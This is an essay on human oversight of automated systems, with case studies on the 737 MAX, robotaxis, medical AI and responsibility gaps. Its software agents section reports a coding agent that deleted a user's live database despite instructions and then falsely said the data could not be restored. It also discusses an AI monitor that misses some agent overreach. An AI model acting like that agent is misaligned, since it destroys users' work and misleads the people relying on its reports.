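It is hard to know when to intervene if the machine is usually more accurate than the person overseeing it. Suppose a machine and a person each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the machine gets 20 wrong while the person gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about two questions. They will disagree on about 116, and the machine will be right on about 98 of those. Always overruling the machine when they disagree would raise the number of errors from 20 to 100,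 while never overruling it would leave the number at 20. To do better than the machine alone, the person has to be right in more than half of the cases in which they overrule it. Since they are right in only about 16% of all disagreements, they need some way to tell when the machine is more likely to be wrong.

### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If results follow a bell curve, a typical pair's result would rank at about the 41st percentile of the results the better one achieved alone.

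The average combines two different results. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse. One would expect this if people overrule a good machine too often and in the wrong cases. This is a problem for anyone who wants human reviewers for highly capable systems, because those are the systems whose results people seem most likely to make worse.

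Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, this time by 0.35. The second figure is more relevant to whether a company's AI needs a member of staff, because the first measures only how much AI helps the staff.

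That second figure is based on less evidence, because only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents also found and read the papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe their own checks of 30 papers at each stage as small. Results varied between experiments far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Pairs did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. Participants recruited through online crowdwork sites benefited less from the AI than others did, which supports the complaint that many experiments underestimate professionals. Either pattern could have another cause, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

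These results are also limited as evidence about human oversight because most such experiments measure average performance, while an overseer's main purpose may be to prevent a few disasters. In 10,000 cases, a system might make 200 minor errors and ten catastrophic ones, each as harmful as 100 minor errors. The total harm is 200 + 1,000, or 1,200 units. A reviewer who adds 100 minor errors but catches four of the catastrophic ones reduces it to 300 + 600, or 900. The number of errors rises from 210 to 306, so the reviewer would appear to make things worse in an experiment that only counted errors.

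This defence works only if reviewers catch catastrophic errors. Research on vigilance suggests that reviewers are most likely to miss rare errors, at least when nothing about the case looks unusual.

### Losing the skill

Deskilling is the loss of an ability after a machine has been doing the task or helping with it. It is hard to study because researchers have to take the machine away. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate means fewer patients later develop cancer or die of it.

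Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such software, in a paper published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software's arrival caused this fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

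The study can't establish that, because the examinations weren't randomly assigned. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over a career. The doctors may have kept their ability but got used to searching less carefully, which might be easier to reverse.

A newer study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They used a related measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

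| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same at the end as at the start. They had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

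The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. With only six such doctors, the Norwegian study could easily have missed a moderate decline. The software also made no clear difference to their detection rate while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Unlike the Norwegians, the Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations during a period when AI was part of routine practice, and switching back and forth may affect people differently from giving up a tool altogether.

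Medical AI could plausibly deskill doctors, but the evidence so far is one worrying result and one reassuring one. The Norwegian trainees may matter more in the long run. If doctors train with software that finds polyps for them and don't get better at finding them alone, hospitals could end up with the later generation of unskilled operators that Bainbridge warned about, even if no individual doctor loses a skill.

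### Counting on someone who cannot help

A person may be free to stop a machine but lack the time, information or practice to do it well. How often this happens varies greatly from job to job. There is good evidence that drivers need seconds to intervene that they may not have, and that people often combine their own judgement with an AI's badly. The evidence is weaker on how experienced professionals cope when a familiar aid fails.

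An overseer who catches only three failures in ten is still better than none, provided that they don't cause as much harm in other ways as they prevent and that everything else stays the same. Removing the pilots from Air France 447, for example, would not have saved it, because the autopilot had already disconnected.

A company that relies on a human overseer may leave out other safeguards. Suppose it approves a machine on the assumption that the overseer will catch 90% of dangerous failures, but the overseer catches only 30%. Seven times as many failures get through as the company planned for. If the company would otherwise have paid for an automatic fallback that caught 80%, three and a half times as many get through as would have with the fallback alone. The overseer prevents some harm, but the public is less safe because the company relied on them instead of the fallback.

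## Designs that combine high automation with human control

Designers can address many of the reasons people intervene badly. They can give an overseer more time and clearer information, and build a fallback for when the overseer does nothing. In Shneiderman's framework, which puts automation and human control on separate axes, the goal is usually to provide high levels of both.

He illustrates this with four ways of giving a hospital patient morphine:

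| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little automation** | A drip bag releases a fixed amount | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose |
| **Much automation** | A machine sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a suitable dose and prevents an overdose |

A machine that sets a patient's dose of painkiller by itself is seriously limited, because its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. Patients know how much pain they feel, but they might take too much of the drug. Pumps that let patients squeeze a trigger for a dose therefore typically ignore further squeezes for six to ten minutes afterward and limit the total over one to four hours. In the design Shneiderman prefers, software also adjusts the dose to the patient and the illness, and staff in a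 control centre monitor hundreds of pumps for misuse and power failures.

Shneiderman doesn't recommend combining high automation with human control for everything. People ride bicycles and play the piano because they enjoy doing it themselves. Airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes have to act before a person could, so they need full machine control. He also warns against going too far in either direction. Too much human control lets a train driver take a curve too fast, or a drunk driver start a car, which a breath-test lock on the ignition prevents. His main example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX.

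### Deciding different things, or the same thing

Automation can increase without reducing people's control if the machine makes decisions they are happy to leave to it. Someone taking a photograph chooses the subject and the moment, while the camera sets the focus and exposure. People and machines can also work on different timescales. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, gives the example of aviation, where automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots control the aircraft from minute to minute, and airline managers plan maintenance from week to week. If pilots had to adjust the engines themselves, they would have less control over the flight because they would have little attention left for it.

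High automation and human control conflict when a person and a machine have to decide the same thing in the same second. Suppose a car's software brakes for what it has classified as a pedestrian. The driver sees that it is a plastic bag and that a lorry is close behind, and presses the accelerator. The car can't do both, so its designers have to decide in advance which command takes priority. If the driver has priority, the software can't save a pedestrian whom the driver has mistaken for a bag, but if the software has priority, the driver can't correct its mistakes.

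Shneiderman wants people to be able to override machines, but he also wants machines to prevent some unsafe actions, and he gives no general rule for when these goals conflict. For example, he leaves open whether a car should refuse to go more than 20 miles an hour over the speed limit, which would save many lives but might delay a parent taking an injured child to hospital. In 2020 he acknowledged that researchers still needed objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, it is hard to test whether a design provides a lot of both.

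### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots and software moved the same part of the aircraft at the same time, and the pilots failed to overcome the software. That part, the horizontal stabiliser, is a movable surface at the tail that tilts the nose up or down. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff wrote, the crashes killed 346 people.

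The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, so MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, although the actual angle was normal. The pilots could reverse this with electric switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. It did this more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

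Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Shneiderman attributes this to the designers' belief that the system could not fail, but investigators found that Boeing had considered that it might. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing rated an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it promptly.

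Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT. The committee found from the flight data that the Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds. But he only used the electric switches, which move the stabiliser itself, after MCAS had been running for ten seconds the first time and eight seconds the second. The stabiliser moves 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so it takes a little over nine seconds to move the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command at low speed. A pilot who responded within three seconds would have had about a third of that movement to correct.

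Boeing's simulator tests also understated how hard this hazard was to handle. They covered a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, but not the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would correct each in turn. The tests also moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only one problem to recognise. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These looked like separate problems, and their single cause was hidden from the crews.

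One alert might have pointed to that cause. The certified design called for every MAX to display it when the two angle sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error after the aircraft entered service, concluded that it did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in the next software update.

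The pilots also had an override, a pair of switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. The day before the crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a different Lion Air crew used the switches and landed safely. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped by warning them that the aircraft was diving. That crew's captain did not report the stall warning or the use of the switches, so the next crew took off without knowing about either.

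After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered that Boeing's flight manual include an instruction to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew used them four months later. But the switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser. It was still holding the nose down, so the crew had to keep pulling hard on the column. They appear, from the flight data, to have reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

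The airlines and crews may share some of the blame. The KNKT identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including poor maintenance records and weaknesses in the crew's flying and communication that had already appeared in training. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, quotes a KNKT investigator as saying that the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. If so, either a better crew or a second sensor might have saved the aircraft. Boeing could have given MCAS a second sensor on every aircraft, but it could not guarantee an excellent crew on every flight.

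The redesigned MCAS uses both angle-of-attack sensors. It can't operate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and it can operate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved, according to congressional testimony by the FAA's deputy administrator (Air101, 2019). The readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so the new software would have kept MCAS off on both, whatever the pilots did.

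### What a person needs in order to take over

Six design conditions follow from the need to detect a problem, diagnose it and act in time, and the original 737 MAX fell short on all of them:

| Condition | What it requires | On the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Visible state | The person can see what the machine is doing and why | The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, but no display named MCAS or the faulty sensor |
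| Early warning | An alert comes before the situation is critical and points to the cause | The stall warning began at take-off, before MCAS acted, but suggested a different problem |
| Enough time | The person has as long as people really take, including slow ones | Boeing assumed three seconds, and the captain took eight to ten |
| A working override | It stops the machine and leaves the person able to do the job | The cut-out switches also disconnected the pilots' electric control |
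| Practice | The person has rehearsed this failure with its real alarms | Pilots moving to the MAX did not learn about MCAS or repeat the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |
| A safe fallback | Harm is limited even if nobody responds | MCAS kept pushing the nose down |

Meeting most of these conditions may not be enough. If each of the first five held in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59% (0.9⁵). In practice, the conditions are not independent. On the MAX, one bad sensor triggered MCAS and also set off misleading alarms in the cockpit. The fallback is therefore especially important, since it is the only condition that does not depend on the person.

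Companies may be tempted to do without an automatic safeguard. Uber's engineers had disabled emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the system often braked for obstacles that weren't there. According to a commentary in The Conversation, Uber appears to have assumed that the safety driver would always be able to stop in time. The false alarms were a real problem, but Uber dealt with them by removing the safeguard that did not depend on the driver's attention.

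Clearer alerts would make takeovers easier, but more alerts might not. The NTSB recommended systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alarms go off together, because a single fault can trigger warnings in every system that uses the bad data. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking how pilots respond. Designers could then base the time they allow for a response on observed behaviour instead of a figure from official guidance.

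### Robotaxis that ask for help

A driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to, so its fallback has to keep it safe for the first few seconds. Remote staff can then help with problems that leave more time. Waymo described its procedure in 2024:

1. The car meets something that its software can't interpret with enough confidence, such as traffic cones that may or may not close a lane. It sends a question to a remote assistant, who can see live video from the car and a model of what its sensors have detected.
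2. The assistant answers the question. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in complex cases, propose a path.
3. The software compares the answer with its own information and chooses how to proceed. It does the steering and braking throughout.

The remote assistant decides what a scene means and the software drives, partly because video and commands take time to travel. With a total delay of half a second, a car moving at 30 miles an hour would cover nearly seven metres before a remote driver's reaction reached it. If the car is stopped and waiting for an assistant's decision, a late reply only holds up traffic.

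The software is a weak check on the assistant when the car asked for help because it couldn't answer the question itself. In Austin, for example, an assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus. A safer design might accept "wait" from one assistant but require two to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each were independently wrong once in 100 times, both would be wrong once in 10,000. They would probably do worse than that because they would be looking at the same video. Each such question would also take twice as much staff time.

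On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human assistant for confirmation first. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for help at once that staff could not answer promptly, and stationary Waymos added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

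Remote assistants who can easily handle ordinary demand can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. In February 2026, Waymo told US senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. Suppose a smaller company with a similar ratio has 25 assistants for 1,000 cars. On an ordinary day, each car sends one question an hour, which takes 30 seconds to answer, so only about eight assistants are busy at once. In a power cut, each car needs help again five minutes after its last answer, but the assistants can answer only 50 questions a minute. Eventually, each car waits about 14 and a half minutes for every five it spends driving, and about 725 cars are waiting at any moment. The company would need at least 91 assistants to avoid a queue.

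Hiring that many people for a rare event would be expensive. Waymo said it would instead give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. If the cars in the example needed help only a tenth as often, about ten assistants could keep up. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often the assistants had been correcting the software rather than just confirming what it was already going to do.

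Many stopped cars can block a fire engine, so a company has to test its fallback at the scale of the whole fleet and plan staffing for events that affect every car at once.

### Breast screening

In medicine, people often have more time, and designers can automate much of the work while leaving the decision to them. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southern Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk images.

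A radiologist still looked at every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. However, under the trial's registered plan, radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of risk by default, unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues followed in *The Lancet* in 2026 with the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due:

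| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms, share of women | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Interval cancers matter more, because many of them were missed by screening and then grew. There were 82 with AI and 93 without it, or 12% fewer per woman. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial is good evidence that the new procedure was not much worse, but it doesn't establish that it was better.

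Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have been harmless. Longer follow-up should help to distinguish the two.

The trial compared two ways of using radiologists and had no group in which the software worked alone, so it could not measure how much the remaining radiologist contributed. It also tested one company's software in one country's screening programme, and readers elsewhere might be more prone to automation bias when they see a low score. Still, it is a good example of a design that reduces people's work while leaving the decision to them. The software directed the second radiologist to the tenth or so of mammograms where a second reading was most likely to help.

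### Software agents

Software agents take too many steps for a person to review each one, so designers have to choose which steps need approval. A sensible rule is to require approval for actions that can't be undone. An agent that handles a firm's bills might read invoices and prepare payments by itself, but wait for a person's approval before sending money.

Unlike an approval step, a limit on what the agent can do works even when nobody is paying attention. If the agent can spend at most $500 a day and a bookkeeper checks the account every evening, the firm can lose no more than $500 before someone has a chance to notice, even if the agent is much less reliable than the firm believed. Limits on access have the same advantage, because an agent can't delete a file it has no permission to change.

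Telling an agent not to do something is a much weaker safeguard than making it unable to do it. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a program with an agent from the software company Replit, and had told it not to make any changes. It deleted his live database anyway, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a program could no longer reach the live data. The ability to undo an agent's actions should also not depend on the agent. Lemkin recovered the data because the backup was outside the agent's control, and he might have given up if he had believed it.

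Most of the available measurements of how people supervise agents come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. In an earlier analysis, the company found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention, provided they are watching.

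Designers can also limit what a system can access, so that it asks for permission less often and each request is more worth reading. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to approved files and websites had reduced its permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. For the programmer in the earlier example, who receives 100 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, the same cut would leave 16 a day. If all the harmful requests were still among them, one in 160 would be harmful.

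Software can also do some of the approving. Anthropic tested a second model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Such a reviewer is probably better than a person who approves everything, but worse than a careful person who reads each request. It makes the most sense alongside fixed limits, which still apply when the reviewer misses something.

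Logs are useful mainly after the event. A record of what an agent did, with which permissions and on whose approval, lets an organisation find the cause of a problem and reverse what it can. The agent should not be able to edit the log, and someone has to read it. Knight Capital's staff failed to read their system's warning emails.

### When the person should not have the last word

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only air traffic controller on duty in that sector was handling two workstations, and part of his warning equipment was unavailable because of maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision.

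Both aircraft carried automatic collision-avoidance systems, which exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Seven seconds after the controller's instruction, the Russian crew received an automatic instruction to climb and the cargo crew received one to descend. The cargo crew obeyed. The Russian crew had already begun to descend, as the controller had instructed. He then repeated his instruction, and they kept descending. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

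The German investigators found that the rules on which instruction pilots should follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller had no display of what the automatic system had told either crew, so he did not know he was contradicting it. Better staffing and clearer information might have prevented the accident, but so would a rule giving the system priority. Pilots must now follow the system's instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

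Xu argues that people should keep ultimate authority over AI systems that work alongside them. That principle would not have helped the crew at Überlingen decide what to do, because the air traffic controller and the collision-avoidance system gave them conflicting instructions within seconds. People can still have the final say over such a system by deciding beforehand when to obey it. They then have time to study its record and consult each other, unlike a crew 36 seconds from a collision.

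A designer can work out roughly when an override is worth having. Let B be the harm that a correct override prevents, C the harm that a mistaken one causes, and q the chance that a person who overrides is right. Overrides reduce harm on average only if

q × B > (1 − q) × C, or q > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken override does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents, more than 90% of people's overrides have to be correct for overriding to reduce harm overall. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no questions.

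Designers have good reason to restrict overrides when a mistake would be catastrophic and the person has worse information than the machine and no time to get more. The case is stronger when several people have to coordinate. Two pilots who each chose at random whether to climb or descend would pick the same direction half the time and might still collide. A collision-avoidance system is useful largely because each crew can expect the other to obey it.

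These designs assume that the machine's information is good. The collision-avoidance system at Überlingen was working correctly, while MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor. A rule that pilots must always obey the automation would have prevented the Überlingen collision but guaranteed the two MCAS crashes. Before restricting human override, designers should at least make sure that a single bad reading can't trigger the automated action.

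A restriction can also cause harm by blocking the right action. Shneiderman approves of the lock that prevents pilots from reversing an airliner's engines until sensors in the landing gear detect that it is on the ground. In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a shifting wind. Its wheels did not press down firmly enough for the sensors to register the landing, so the pilots could not use reverse thrust for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The lock is probably still worth having, since reversing the engines in flight can destroy an aircraft, but its designers defined "on the ground" too narrowly.

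In less urgent cases, a designer can make an override slower instead of removing it. A firm might let anyone stop its payment agent immediately, but require a second person's agreement to raise its spending limit. Stopping the agent delays a few payments, while raising the limit by mistake could do the firm far more harm. The same arrangement would be dangerous on an aircraft or a motorway, where stopping is not always safe and a second person may not respond in time.

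## Who answers when people leave the loop

Accountability means having to explain an outcome and face consequences for it. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and legal liability means having to pay compensation or accept a punishment. One person often has all three, but someone can have one without another. If a lorry's brakes fail because a supplier secretly used bad steel, the haulage company may have to compensate an injured cyclist even though none of its staff did anything wrong. A minister may have to answer to parliament for the mistake of an official she has never met. A manager who bullies a tired driver into another shift deserves blame for the crash that follows, even if nobody can prove in court what he said.

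If a driverless car injures someone, a law can make the manufacturer pay. It is harder to ensure that someone can explain the crash and that the people at fault are held responsible.

### Harm without a culprit

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that some machines will cause harm for which nobody is fairly responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
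2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides this control. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for it.
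5. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

A growing number of harms will then have no responsible person, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

A candle is an ordinary machine in this sense. Someone whose candle burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias contrasts this with a set of lifts in an office tower whose software learns where people are waiting by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes. If a lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and a business deal falls through, the manufacturer can reply that the software had changed itself since the company installed it.

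Having a human expert check each decision and take responsibility for it is an obvious remedy, but often an impractical one. Matthias argues that people want many of these machines because no expert is available, as with software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas. Other machines work too fast, or handle too many variables at once, for anyone to supervise them.

His fourth step is open to doubt. The lift company could have known that its lifts would occasionally strand someone, even if nobody there could have known that this executive would get stuck that day. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but most people would still blame the owner for letting it run loose. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. He also sets aside statistical knowledge, because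 knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost optimally does not rule out an error. That is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without being certain of the result.

American negligence law usually asks whether someone failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. What people can foresee depends partly on how hard they look. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. Designers who sleep in beds might not think of this, but a tester in a country where many people sleep on floor mats probably would. Smart and colleagues concede that developers can't fully control what such machines do. But they have a great deal of control over how much they test a machine and how clearly they explain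 its limits, so a court can ask whether they did enough.

The argument also applies to fewer machines than it may seem to. If a driverless taxi's software changes only when the company releases an update, the company can test each version before anyone rides in it. Part of the problem remains, because a neural network contains no list of rules that an inspector could read. Engineers have to infer what it has learned from its behaviour in tests, which have limits.

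### Did somebody choose the risk?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates any responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of technology. Societies have extended it before, for example when they began to hold companies to account as well as individuals.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there is a gap, but for a different reason. They think a harm may be blameless, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van. Otherwise, the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. On this view, blame depends on whether the machine these people built and approved had a morally acceptable level of risk.

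The philosopher Peter Königs takes a middle position. According to Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, he accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks they need not worry us much. If a manufacturer, programmer or operator was careless or malicious, that person is to blame, however autonomous the machine was, so gaps can arise only where nobody behaved badly.

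Champagne replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. People hold each other responsible partly to deter harm, so they lose something valuable if they can't. But he also says that only a machine with something like free will creates a gap, and that nobody has built such a machine yet. He does not count a robot as truly autonomous if its manufacturer demonstrably contributed to its harmful act, so by his standard a driverless taxi does not create a gap. His practical advice is still useful. He wants the people who release a machine to accept the consequences publicly beforehand, because once it has done harm, each of them can claim that their own decision did not cause it.

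John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are good. He argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people often face choices in which every option wrongs someone. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator has to leave one patient without it, and may feel guilty for years although she did nothing wrong. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to bear that guilt. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Danaher is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability, so his view is compatible with compensating the families.

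A machine can spare a doctor from choosing between patients, but someone still has to set the rule it follows. If a hospital installs software that favours younger patients, its managers have adopted that policy and should have to defend it in public. Danaher's argument is more convincing for the doctor who would otherwise have to choose at the bedside than for the people who set the rule.

### Tracking and tracing

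Diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", usually without defining it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for it, which they also intend for civilian systems.

The first condition is tracking. A system must adjust its behavior to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well by detecting snow, because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, but it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A system can therefore give good results for a long time without meeting the tracking condition.

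The second is tracing. At least one person who helped to design or use the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Likewise, someone can be responsible for what a machine does because of a decision they made months before.

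Neither condition requires a person in the loop. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. A breath-test lock on a car's ignition stops a drunk driver from driving home, but it responds to the reasons of the legislators who required it. Having a person in the loop is also not enough to meet the conditions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation telling other governments that an operator who approves a weapon's recommended strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

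The two conditions are easier to state than to apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to those reasons. They also accept that a system can meet both conditions and still do wrong if the people who control it have bad aims.

They argue that lawmakers can achieve only so much by naming someone responsible. Courts can sometimes order a person to pay compensation just because they caused the harm, but a criminal conviction usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Punishing an overseer who lacked these would be unfair and difficult.

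### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, human operators often take the blame even though they had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank, and the inference was wrong. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. It later came out that the clogged pipe that started the trouble had caused problems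 for weeks, and that the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. A presidential commission described failures throughout the system, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

Elish sees the same pattern in coverage of Air France 447, whose crew stalled the plane after ice blocked its airspeed probes. Airbus already knew that the probes on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned such details much later. The rules for certifying autopilots also shift blame to the pilot. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when it disconnects as designed, any failure after that is officially the pilot's.

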